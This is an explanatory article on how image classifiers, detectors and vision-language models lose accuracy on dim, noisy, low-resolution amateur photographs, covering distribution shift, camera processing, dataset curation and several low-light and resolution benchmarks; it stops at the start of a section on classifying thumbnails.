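# How vision models perform on dim, low-resolution and amateur photographs

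## Curated training photographs and the photographs people take

A vision model takes a photograph and returns a label, a location or a written answer. Developers train it on a large collection of pictures, mostly from the web, photo-sharing sites or commercial photo libraries. Its users photograph whatever is in front of them, usually with a phone, often indoors in the evening, and without much thought for focus or framing. Accuracy on such photographs can fall well below the published figure, by an amount that depends on the model and the fault in the picture.

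### Classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

An image classifier computes a probability for every label on a fixed list and gives the whole picture the most probable one. It is trained on pictures that people have already labelled, usually from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. A training program runs each picture through the classifier, compares the probabilities with the correct label, and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly to make that label more probable. After many passes, the classifier responds to whatever pixel patterns separate the categories in those particular pictures.

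An object detector finds several things in one picture and puts a labelled box around each. Its training data take more work to prepare because someone has to draw the boxes. COCO, a standard collection, covers 80 categories. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) tested 16 detectors in *SNAP* and noted that most begin with a network already trained on ImageNet and then continue training on COCO, so a gap in ImageNet can affect the detector too.

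A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, such as a question, and answers in text. VLMs handle the photographs that people send to AI assistants. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes the usual design, which joins an image encoder to a large language model. The encoder converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model takes as input along with the words of the question. The VLM LLaVA uses the encoder from an earlier model, CLIP, which learned from images and their accompanying texts, with no fixed list of labels. CLIP's training adjusted an image encoder and a text encoder together until an image and its own text gave similar vectors and mismatched pairs gave dissimilar ones. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*,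 collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, using the page title and the image's alternative text as the description.

### Distribution shift

The images a model is used on usually differ in some way from its training images, a difference called distribution shift. Let P(x, y) be the probability of drawing image x with correct label y from the source of the training set, and let Q(x, y) be the same probability for the images that users submit. P(x, y) equals P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how common the image is and P(y | x) is how likely each label is given the image. Q(x, y) factors the same way. Under covariate shift, Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y | x) equals P(y | x).

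Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists changes of lighting, JPEG compression and low colour saturation among the causes of covariate shift. Poor light normally fits the definition, because a cup in a dim kitchen is still a cup. It stops fitting when a photograph is nearly black, because a cup and a shoe may then produce the same pixels, and the most likely label depends on what people tend to photograph in the dark.

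A model's expected error is its average loss over a distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it once for training and once for use. In simplified notation, for a model h and a loss ℓ that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

Error in training: R_P(h) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(y, h(x))

Error in use: R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(y, h(x))

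Both sums run over every possible image and label. Under covariate shift the second is a reweighted version of the first, as *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives:

R_Q(h) = Σ P(x, y) · w(x) · ℓ(y, h(x)), where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The weight w(x) is how many times more common an image is in use than in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that dim photographs make up 1 percent of the training distribution and 30 percent of what users send, and that a classifier gets 5 percent of bright photographs wrong and 60 percent of dim ones. Its expected error is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 5.6 percent, in training and 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 21.5 percent, in use. The training average barely reflects the errors on dim photographs, each of which has a weight of 30.

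If the training distribution contains no dim photographs, P(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. The training error stays at 5 percent however the classifier performs on dim photographs, so the error in use could be anywhere between 3.5 and 33.5 percent.

Theorists have tried to close this gap by bounding a model's error in use by its training error plus terms that measure the shift. One such bound has a term for the change in the images and another for the change in labelling. Chen and Xia prove that the labelling term becomes arbitrary and impossible to estimate when the two sets of images do not overlap. Their own bound, which pairs images in use mainly with nearby training images, still works without overlap. It assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change as the image changes. If small changes in pixels can change a network's output sharply, that limit is loose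 and the guarantee is weak.

### From scene to file

A photograph can pick up such differences at every stage between the scene and the model. Light enters through the lens, and a phone's small aperture collects about a hundredth of the light that a typical DSLR (a larger camera with interchangeable lenses) does, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021). The light lands on a sensor, roughly 5 by 4 millimetres in a phone and 36 by 24 in many DSLRs, where a grid of photodiodes converts it into electrical charge. The camera amplifies the weak signal, and the noise with it, by a gain that the ISO setting controls. The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software that turn raw sensor readings into a viewable picture. It subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives even in darkness, fills in defective pixels and evens out the fall-off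 of light towards the edges. Each photodiode sits under a single red, green or blue filter, so the ISP must interpolate the two missing colours at every pixel. It then corrects for the colour of the light, compresses 1,024 or more levels of tone into as few as 256, and smooths away noise, sometimes removing fine detail too. Most modern phones also merge a burst of several frames into one. The camera may then resize the picture before compressing it, typically as a JPEG, and can store the time, place and exposure settings in the file as metadata. Finally, the model's own software resizes the picture, to 224 by 224 pixels in Wang and colleagues' work.

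### What curation removes

Stock-photo agencies, which license pictures to publishers and advertisers, publish their grounds for refusing a photograph. Shutterstock's *Photo and Video Quality Requirements* bars from its creative marketplace any picture with a blurred subject, poor exposure, excessive noise, visible compression or an accidental colour cast. It also bars pictures with a tilted horizon, a distracting object, stained clothes or dirty fingernails. Shutterstock's *What are the technical requirements for images?* sets a minimum of 4 megapixels. Adobe's *Technical and legal requirements for photo submission* (2026) requires 4 to 100 megapixels, sharp focus and good light, and allows phone photographs that meet the standard. In its guide for contributors, Adobe warns that moderators may reject an exposure that is true to the scene because it is unsuitable for stock, so an accurate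 photograph of a dark room can be refused for being dark.

Getty Images (2026) documents a model with this kind of training set in a model card, a short published description of a model and its limits. Getty and its partners supplied high-resolution photographs, illustrations and other stills, all owned or licensed and none scraped from the internet. The training data run to October 2023. The card's list of limitations includes malformed hands, social bias and badly rendered text, but nothing about light or resolution. Because this model generates images, the card is not evidence of how well any model recognises a dim photograph, though it does show what a professional training set contains.

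*Segment Anything* (2023) is more relevant because it describes a Meta model that analyses images, tracing the outlines of the objects in them. Meta licensed 11 million photographs for it from a photo company and reduced each to 1,500 pixels on the shorter side. Licensed photographs may not all meet the standard for creative stock, however. Shutterstock, for example, licenses photographs that fail only on quality to customers who train vision models, and rejects them outright only if they have an egregious fault.

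Web collections are filtered more coarsely. *TuringViT* (2026), an image encoder, drew on two public web collections, DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, and discarded images with extremely low resolution, severe blur, little texture or abnormal proportions. *OpenMedReason* (2026), a medical dataset, requires a shorter side of at least 224 pixels and a minimum sharpness score, and excludes pictures with visible JPEG blocks. Neither lists exposure as a criterion, but a dark picture has little contrast and may well fail a test of texture or sharpness. Small pictures are common where no such filter applies. In *Chitrakshara* (2026), a web collection for Indian languages, 22.5 percent of images are under 200 pixels wide or high.

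Even the standard research collections consist of small images. *Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026) gives a median size of 500 by 375 pixels for ImageNet and 640 by 480 for COCO, both under a third of a megapixel. An ordinary phone photograph has many more pixels, so its overall size is seldom the problem, but the object in it may cover too few of them.

### Camera settings in 13 training datasets

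Kotseruba and Tsotsos used metadata to study the conditions in which people took the pictures in common training sets. They chose 13 datasets with a total of about 1.3 billion images, of which they could still obtain 980 million. They then looked for tags recording shutter speed, ISO and F-number (a measure of aperture, in which a lower number means a wider opening). Only 44.7 million images, 3.3 percent of the total, had all three tags.

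| Dataset | Year | Images | Share with all three tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 2007 | 10,000 | 29.7% |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 1.6 million | 3.8% |
| SBU | 2011 | 1.0 million | 49.2% |
| COCO | 2014 | 164,000 | 41.8% |
| OpenImages v7 | 2016 | 1.9 million | 0.1% |
| YFCC15M | 2016 | 15.4 million | 61.6% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 3.2% |
| ImageNet21K | 2021 | 13.2 million | 6.1% |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12.4 million | 2.3% |
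| WIT | 2021 | 26.5 million | 45.7% |
| LAION400M | 2021 | 413.6 million | 1.4% |
| Wukong | 2022 | 101.4 million | 0.1% |
| COYO | 2022 | 747.0 million | 2.1% |

The settings cluster around a few values, with f-numbers peaking at 2.8, 4, 5.6 and 8, ISO at 100, 200 and 400, and shutter speeds at 1/125, 1/60 and 1/30 of a second. Between 50 and 80 percent of the images were taken on automatic settings. In the pooled data, 72 percent were automatic and 26 percent manual, where "automatic" includes modes in which the photographer sets the aperture or shutter speed and the camera sets the rest. An earlier, smaller study, *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019), found similar distributions of ISO and exposure time in COCO and VOC2007.

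To compare different combinations of settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos computed an exposure value (EV), which counts in stops, each a halving or doubling of the light recorded:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

N is the F-number and t is the exposure time in seconds. A picture taken at f/4, 1/60 of a second and ISO 200 has a value of about 9. When the two researchers photographed objects for their own test set, the camera's automatic settings gave values near 11 in light like an overcast day's and near 5 in light like twilight. They concluded from the spread of values that people took most of the dataset images in well-lit rooms or outdoors, and they inferred from the share of automatic settings that most are well exposed.

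The exposure values are better evidence than the use of automatic mode, because a phone on automatic in a dark kitchen may still take a noisy or blurred picture.

Both conclusions rest on the few images that kept their tags, which are not a random sample. Datasets from curated sources such as Flickr and Wikipedia generally retain metadata for 30 to 60 percent of images, while those from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, retain it for 1 to 6 percent. Four datasets (COYO, WIT, YFCC15M and LAION400M) supply about 96 percent of the tagged pictures, so the pooled percentages mainly describe those four. The evidence for ImageNet comes from about 60,000 pictures out of 1.6 million. *EXIF as Language* (2023) points out that dataset makers often remove tags for privacy, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos had to leave out Objects365 and Visual Genome because they had lost all of theirs. The untagged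 majority could be darker or brighter than the tagged images. The three tags also don't record whether the subject was in focus or in the frame.

Age is another bias in the same data, since most ImageNet and COCO pictures are more than a decade old. ImageNet's category for phones consists largely of flip phones and phones with keyboards, while its iPod category contains devices that look like a modern smartphone. Many of the vision models that Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested labelled current phones as iPods.

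### Three meanings of "non-professional"

The iPod error comes from unfamiliar subject matter, so better light would not fix it. People who call a photograph non-professional may mean that its subject matter is unfamiliar, its technical quality is poor (exposure, noise, focus, resolution, compression), or its composition is careless (angle, cropping, clutter around the subject). Researchers often group the last two. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses "capture bias" to cover the device, point of view and lighting, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) includes positioning and background under the same term.

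Image collections differ in composition even when their technical quality is similar. Greene photographed 810 places, turning a tripod five degrees between shots regardless of what was in view, and compared the variety of the pictures with that of existing datasets. COCO was the least varied of the general image collections, which Greene thinks is probably because its pictures centre on objects. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe COCO as busy and full of small, partly hidden objects, but they were comparing it with pictures of a few objects on a bare table. Filtering can also make one dataset's composition resemble another's. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image of the three collections it compares, possibly because its makers kept pictures that resembled ImageNet's. YFCC, which took Flickr users' uploads with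 little filtering, leans towards outdoor scenes and people.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of subject matter more directly. They trained one model on 100 billion different image-text pairs and an identical one on 10 billion pairs repeated ten times, using the same amount of computation. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from around the world, the model trained on 100 billion pairs identified where a picture came from with 41.7 percent accuracy, compared with 35.9 percent for the other. The larger collection did not significantly improve results on established benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO. They also found that a common quality filter, which uses CLIP to keep images that match their captions, disproportionately removed pictures from less-represented cultures. A dim, tilted photograph of a stove that few web pages show differs from the training pictures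 in lighting, framing and subject. If a model mislabels it, a developer cannot tell from the label alone whether to brighten the picture, crop it or collect more photographs of such stoves.

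## Poor light: exposure, noise and errors

A photograph of a cup in a dim kitchen has lower pixel values than one taken in daylight, because less light reached the sensor. Its pixel values are also less accurate, because random errors that hardly matter in good light are large relative to a weak signal. Software can correct much of the darkness by multiplying every value, but this enlarges the errors by the same factor as the signal.

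### How darkness changes the pixels

An image file does not store brightness in proportion to light. Its values have a gamma encoding, which reserves more of the scale for dark tones. To simulate a darker exposure, a program has to convert the values to linear brightness, reduce that, and encode the result again. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a low-light test of vision-language models, use the following approximation, where x is a pixel value between 0 and 1 and EV is the number of stops lost:

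Linear brightness: L = x^2.2

After the loss of light: L′ = L · 2^(−EV)

Encoded again: x′ = L′^(1/2.2) = x · 2^(−EV/2.2)

Darkening a picture by four stops leaves a sixteenth of the light and lowers a pixel value of 200, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to about 57. Darkening it by nine stops leaves 1/512 of the light and lowers the same pixel to about 12 and white from 255 to 15. Each colour channel then has at most 16 different values, and rounding has merged shades that used to be distinct. Brightening the picture spreads those values over the full scale but cannot restore the lost shades.

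Noise comes on top of this. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random from one exposure to the next. If a photodiode records N photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N, which is the shot noise. Reading out the charge adds an error of its own, the read noise, with variance σ². The ratio of signal to noise is then:

SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

Take a pixel that records 10,000 photons in good light, and suppose a read-noise variance of 25:

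| Stops lost | Photons recorded | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 99.9 | 1% |
| 6 | 156 | 11.6 | 9% |
| 9 | 20 | 2.9 | 34% |

Read noise accounts for 0.25% of the total variance in good light but more than half with nine stops less light, so the quality of the sensor's electronics matters most in the dark. Park and colleagues also model row noise and quantization noise. Row noise shifts every pixel value in a row by the same amount, which produces visible bands. Quantization noise is the rounding error when the camera converts a continuous voltage to a whole number.

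Shrinking the picture removes some of this noise before the image reaches the model. Averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels shrinks independent errors by a factor of ten, which raises the ratio of 2.9 to about 29. Row noise shrinks only by a factor of about three, because the ten pixels in each row share the same error. Averaging also destroys fine detail, so it helps only with subjects that are still recognisable when small. Downsampling also distorts the noise in raw images. Partly for this reason, *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) uses slices of full-size raw images when it simulates low light to test the detection of people.

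### Darkness with and without noise

Park and colleagues released their test in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They took 3,911 frames from 52 3D indoor scenes and darkened each by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops. They made two versions of every darkened frame to measure the two losses separately. The first version only reduces the light, using the formula above.

For the second version, their program undoes the camera's tone curve, gamma encoding, colour correction and white balance, then rearranges the picture into the mosaic of single-colour readings that a sensor records. It adds the four kinds of noise to this raw mosaic, rebuilds a colour picture, darkens it and saves it with 8 bits per channel. Noise has to be added at this stage because a real camera interpolates the missing colours afterwards, which spreads each error into the neighbouring pixels.

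To check their simulation, Park and colleagues simulated the dark photograph in real pairs of bright and dark indoor photographs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between simulated and real noise, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 14.8 with darkening alone to 3.3 with added noise. The real pairs came from a depth camera, so the match may be looser for phones. The simulation is also doubtful at its milder levels. To imitate a capture with few photons, the program divides the signal by a factor of 100 to 300 (6.6 to 8.2 stops), draws random photon counts, and multiplies them by the same factor. Park and colleagues say the noise depends on the level, but they give one range for all five levels, so a picture that is only two stops dark may carry the noise of a far darker one.

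About 9,400 multiple-choice questions accompany the frames. They cover what type of room it is, whether it suits an activity such as sleeping, whether an object is present, what colour something is, and which object is closest. Fixed rules generate the questions and answers from the scenes' labels and depth measurements. Park and colleagues used them to test six open models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model became less accurate as the pictures darkened, and accuracy fell further when the pictures also had noise.

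Random guessing would score 33.35 percent on these questions, so scores of 30 to 35 percent at the two darkest levels are no evidence that the models used the images. A stricter comparison is the no-image baseline, which is GPT-4's score when answering from the text alone. At nine stops, some of the vision-language models scored below this baseline. They would have scored higher by ignoring the picture and guessing from what homes usually contain.

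The wrong answers also followed a pattern, which Park and colleagues examined in one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. At nine stops it answered "black" to 87.7 percent of the colour questions, though black was correct for 15.0 percent. It called 67.0 percent of rooms living rooms, when 32.4 percent were. Asked whether an object was present, it missed 89.4 percent of those that were there and wrongly reported only 5.0 percent of those that were not. "Black" is an accurate description of the pixels and a useless description of the sofa. For someone who relies on an assistant to find things, the missed objects are probably the worse error, because a plain "no" sounds as confident in the dark as in daylight. (Brightening the pictures first helped at the two darkest levels and did harm at the other three.)

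### Over- and underexposure of real objects

A simulation can only contain the faults its designers thought of. Kotseruba and Tsotsos, who found in their survey of camera settings that training photographs were mostly well exposed, also built a test from real photographs. In a blacked-out room with an LED panel on either side, they arranged two to five objects of one kind on a table covered in grey cloth. They used ten kinds of object, including cups, backpacks, ties, laptops and phones, and made ten arrangements of each. They lit the table at 1,000 lux, like an overcast day, and at 10 lux, like twilight.

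For each arrangement and light level, the camera took one picture on automatic and then one at every combination of 18 shutter speeds, 7 ISO values and 5 apertures. The researchers discarded frames in which more than 95 percent of pixels were pure black or pure white, and kept 37,558 photographs. They measured each photograph's exposure in stops from the automatic setting. They ran 52 models on the set: 23 classifiers, 16 detectors and 13 vision-language models.

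Classifiers did best within two stops of the automatic exposure, where eight of the ten strongest matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Outside that range all of them declined, and underexposure hurt more than overexposure. Over the whole set, only two classifiers, both of the CLIP type, averaged about as well as on ImageNet, while the rest fell short by 10 to 50 percent. These averages understate performance on everyday photos, because the grid of settings deliberately gives bad exposures as much weight as good ones.

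Size and training data made a large difference. Every classifier that averaged above 80 percent had at least 200 million parameters and was trained on at least 400 million images. One of the largest, a CLIP-trained ConvNeXt-XXL, named the objects correctly more than 70 percent of the time in both nearly black pictures, five stops too dark, and nearly white ones, eight stops too bright. Its training set, LAION, contains more varied exposures than most. Kotseruba and Tsotsos think this helped, but they did not test it by training the same network on images with less varied exposures.

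Detectors were more fragile than classifiers. Their performance dropped noticeably even within the well-exposed range, and they did worse on overexposed pictures than on underexposed ones, the reverse of the classifiers. The error measure combined missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, and misses made up most of it. When a detector did find an object in a badly exposed picture, it generally put the box in the right place. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute the misses to the ImageNet-trained networks inside most detectors. That would explain why both kinds of model fail at extreme exposures, but not why detectors do worse on overexposed pictures, since a weakness inherited from classifiers should be greater on underexposed ones.

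The camera was a Canon DSLR. A phone has a smaller sensor and merges frames, so its curves could be better or worse. The tripod and the motionless objects also allowed exposures of up to 30 seconds without blur. A handheld camera at 10 lux would need a shorter exposure and a higher ISO, so its pictures would be noisier.

### Different settings, same brightness

Many combinations of shutter speed, ISO and aperture give the same exposure. A photograph taken at ISO 100 and one second is as bright as one taken at ISO 6400 and 1/60 of a second, and the two look alike at a glance. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped such pictures by scene and exposure and checked whether a model's results stayed the same within each group. They called a group unstable if the standard deviation of the results was larger than their mean.

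By that measure, some classifiers were unstable on more than 20 percent of groups, and even the best five were unstable on nearly 10 percent. The instability occurred in well-exposed pictures as well as dark ones. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the standard deviation exceeds the mean only if the model is right on some pictures in the group but fewer than about half. A model that fails on one picture in three therefore doesn't count as unstable, so the true rate of inconsistency is higher.

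*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) trained a simple linear classifier to predict ISO, shutter speed and aperture from the features that pretrained encoders compute from an image. Its accuracy was well above chance for every type of encoder. However, the settings also changed how bright the pictures were, so the classifier may have been relying on brightness. A hidden trace of the settings is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the instability.

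Users can do little about this kind of error. Two photographs of the same cup on the same table can get different labels because the phone set a different ISO, even when both look sharp and bright enough to a person.

### People and models on the same dark pictures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed 8,600 of their photographs to 43 people and asked them to name or count the objects. The 13 vision-language models answered the same questions. The people were right 66 percent of the time, averaged over all exposures. Four models equalled or beat that, led by Qwen2-VL-7B with 77 percent.

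The averages combine two opposite results. On well-exposed pictures, people reached 89 percent and the three best models 77 to 80. People also stayed accurate on overexposed pictures, where they beat nearly every model. On pictures more than three stops too dark, they fell to chance, which lowered their average. The task was also hard for people because each picture appeared for a fifth of a second before a white mask replaced it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose the short display to limit the brain's feedback processing and make the comparison with a network fairer. With more time, people would probably have done better on some of the dim pictures, though not on those that look black.

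Park and colleagues found a similar crossing with open questions, which offer no list of answers. They used OpenEQA, a test of memory for indoor scenes, and darkened the frames with their noisy simulation:

| | Original | 4 stops darker | 7.5 stops darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| People | 85.1 | 74.2 | 50.7 |

GPT-4o lost about 8 points and people lost 34. Part of this difference must come from the display. At 7.5 stops, white has fallen to a pixel value of 24, which is hard to tell from 8 on a monitor, while a network receives the pixel values directly. Guesses based on what homes are usually like may also account for some of GPT-4o's score of 66.8, but Park and colleagues report no text-only score for these questions that would help check this.

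Both experiments compare how models and people perform on dark photographs, so neither shows that models see better in the dark than people do. In a dim room, a person's eyes adapt to the light, and they may see the cup clearly while their phone records a nearly black image. Users can therefore easily misjudge what their camera has captured.

### Photographing a picture instead of an object

Arranging real objects is slow, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos used only ten kinds. The alternative is to photograph existing pictures whose labels are known. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a darkened enclosure. They photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and off, five times on automatic exposure and at 27 or 64 manual settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES,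 has 202,000 photographs.

A screen is a poor stand-in for an object in a dark room because it makes its own light. A real cup dims when the lamp goes off, but a picture of a cup on a screen stays as bright as before. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points in the models compared. A screen is also flat, so it has no shaded side and no curved surface to catch a highlight. The picture on it was already captured once by a camera, in whatever light the original photographer had.

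Printing the pictures solves the first problem. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 of the same images on A4 plastic banners and photographed them lit by two lamps, in six combinations of brightness and direction. They left out the condition with both lamps off because the photographs came out black. This set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the models on both sets. The last row is the average for all 12 models they tested.

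| Model | Original images | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, average of manual settings | Print, automatic exposure | Print, average of manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
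| Average of all 12 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

Models with more varied training again lose less. Photographing the picture a second time, from a screen, can account for only a small part of the loss, because the best manual setting brought ResNet-50 back to 80 percent. The rest comes from exposure. Oddly, automatic exposure did worse for most models than the average manual setting, even though that average includes settings that give almost black or white frames. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that cameras set exposure to suit human taste and not recognition, and they then chose settings by the model's confidence.

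The figures for prints are less certain. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 of the 1,000 images. They first printed each image at its original pixel count on a 600-dots-per-inch page, which makes a picture 500 pixels wide about 2 centimetres across. Average accuracy with automatic exposure was 53.9 percent. Enlarging the print to 13 centimetres and changing nothing else raised it to 86.3 percent, and zooming in as well raised it to 87.6 percent. The same models averaged 28.4 percent on the released photographs of the same 20 images.

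The released photographs are visibly darker and blurrier than any of the new ones. Yuan and colleagues could not match the original lighting exactly, and 20 images is a small sample, but the 32-point gain from a larger print is too large to be chance. The low scores on ImageNet-ES Diverse therefore combine the effects of light, small prints and soft detail, and should not be quoted as the effect of poor light alone. Choosing settings for the model also no longer had an advantage over automatic exposure in any of the four new set-ups.

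Yuan and colleagues then tested four real objects (scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars) under three lights, one of them very dim and one from behind. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 was right in 50 percent of cases and SwinV2-S in 75 percent. Twelve combinations of object and light are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that difficult light still causes ordinary classifiers to fail when the camera photographs objects directly rather than prints or a screen.

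### Models released in 2026

Most of the vision-language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested 16, several of them from 2026, on about 7,200 examples of the kind of scene a robot might meet. Some tasks are multiple-choice questions and others ask the model to locate something. The examples include natural photographs and edited ones, and annotators labelled what makes each one difficult. Four of the labels concern exposure:

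| Model | All examples | Whole picture too bright | Part too bright | Whole picture too dark | Part too dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 53.4 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.3 | 59.6 | 70.6 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 55.8 | 58.8 | 71.3 | 53.4 | 58.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored almost 13 points lower on pictures that were too dark throughout than on those that were too bright throughout. Of the 16 models, half did worse on the dark pictures and half on the bright ones. All 16 scored highest on pictures with a local patch of glare, out of the four conditions. Each condition has different pictures and questions, so the gaps between them do not measure how much poor light lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared the same questions before and after editing the pictures, and the accuracy of Qwen3.6 models fell from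 64.3 to 40.1 percent, but that figure pools poor light with occlusion, odd angles and confusing materials. They also limited every answer to 64 tokens (word fragments), which may have held back models that normally reason at length before answering.

In *VLAN* (2026), a test of accessible navigation, four of six open models had slightly higher success rates at night than in daytime, while all six did worse at dusk than in daytime. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, succeeded in 42.3 percent of night scenes and 39.0 percent of day scenes. The scenes differ between conditions, and a lit street at night may be easier to interpret than an unlit one at dusk.

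In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by rendering the scenes. They placed one computer-generated person 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a virtual camera in morning, noon, evening and midnight light, and asked models whether anyone was there and what the person was doing. In low light and at long range, several small open vision-language models beat a larger commercial one and did much better than the detector YOLO11x. The number of pixels on the person mattered more than the size of the model. For the night pictures, the correct answer depended on whether a human could make the person out, so models were not penalised for missing someone a viewer could not have seen. Yee and colleagues collected 2,000 human judgements and used them to train a program that labelled the rest.

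In November, *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested three models from the second half of the year, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on WHOOPS, a collection of pictures that contradict common sense. It measured how often their answers followed the picture rather than the expectation raised by the words. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the picture in 92.0 percent of cases overall (95 percent interval 88.5 to 95.0) and in 87.9 percent under strong noise. This loss of about four points is small compared with those in the older tests, but the noise was added to pictures of normal brightness, and a photograph taken in a dark kitchen is dark as well as noisy.

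## Low resolution and resizing

A photograph can be bright and free of noise and still contain too little detail for a model to answer correctly. Detail can go missing in four ways:

- The file has few pixels, as with a thumbnail saved from a website.
- The file is large but the subject fills only a small part of it, as with a street sign on the far side of a square.
- The file has many pixels but little detail, because the lens missed focus, the camera moved or compression smoothed the picture. (JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most.)
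- The file has the detail, but the system shrinks the picture before it reaches the model.

If the system's own shrinking removed detail, cropping the original file recovers it and makes a small subject larger in the picture the model receives. Cropping does not help with a thumbnail or a badly blurred photograph, which the user has to replace with a better one.

Shrinking an image can also hide the effect of blur and noise. The older VLMs LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels. In *Believing Is Seeing*, adding blur and noise to the full-size image hardly changed how often their answers followed the picture. Adding them after shrinking lowered that rate to between 34 and 37 percent at the strongest blur. Shrinking averages over so many pixels that a slight blur disappears. A test that blurs full-size files may therefore make a model look robust to blur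 when the model never receives the sharp detail anyway.

### What shrinking removes

Any picture is a sum of light and dark patterns, some broad and some fine. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Each repeat needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so a picture W pixels wide can hold at most W/2 repeats. A phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide can hold 2,016, and a copy 224 pixels wide can hold 112. Good resizing software averages neighbouring pixels before discarding any, which removes the patterns too fine for the copy to hold. Software that only keeps every eighteenth pixel turns those patterns into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing.

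Enlarging the copy does not bring the fine patterns back. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0 and 200, and the program replaces them with their average, 100. The pairs 200 and 0, or 100 and 100, would have given the same result, so nothing in the small file shows which pair was there. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, state the general rule. If T is the fact of interest, X the image sent to the model and g any method of interpolation, then:

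I(T; g(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This limit does not apply to a crop from the original, because the crop contains pixels that X does not. Super-resolution programs add plausible detail learned from other pictures, and that detail may not match the scene.

Enlarging can still help a model use the detail that remains, because of how most current image encoders work. A vision transformer cuts the picture into fixed-size squares called patches, typically 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels (Schild and de Melo, 2026, *Can't Find Waldo*), and turns each into a vector called a token. An input of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. Software has to enlarge a 32-pixel thumbnail sevenfold to fill that input, so each patch shows an area only 2.3 thumbnail pixels across. For a 16-pixel thumbnail, the area is 1.1 pixels across. The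 encoder learned from patches containing edges and texture, but these are almost smooth blends of one or two colours.

Apparent size can matter even when no detail is missing. In 2019 Touvron and colleagues described a mismatch between how ImageNet classifiers were usually trained and how they were tested. Training code cut a random part out of each picture and enlarged it to 224 pixels, while test code shrank the whole picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side and kept the middle. With the usual settings, objects looked about a fifth smaller in testing than in training. Testing on somewhat larger images raised accuracy, and briefly retraining the last layers at the new size raised it further.

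### Classifying thumbnails

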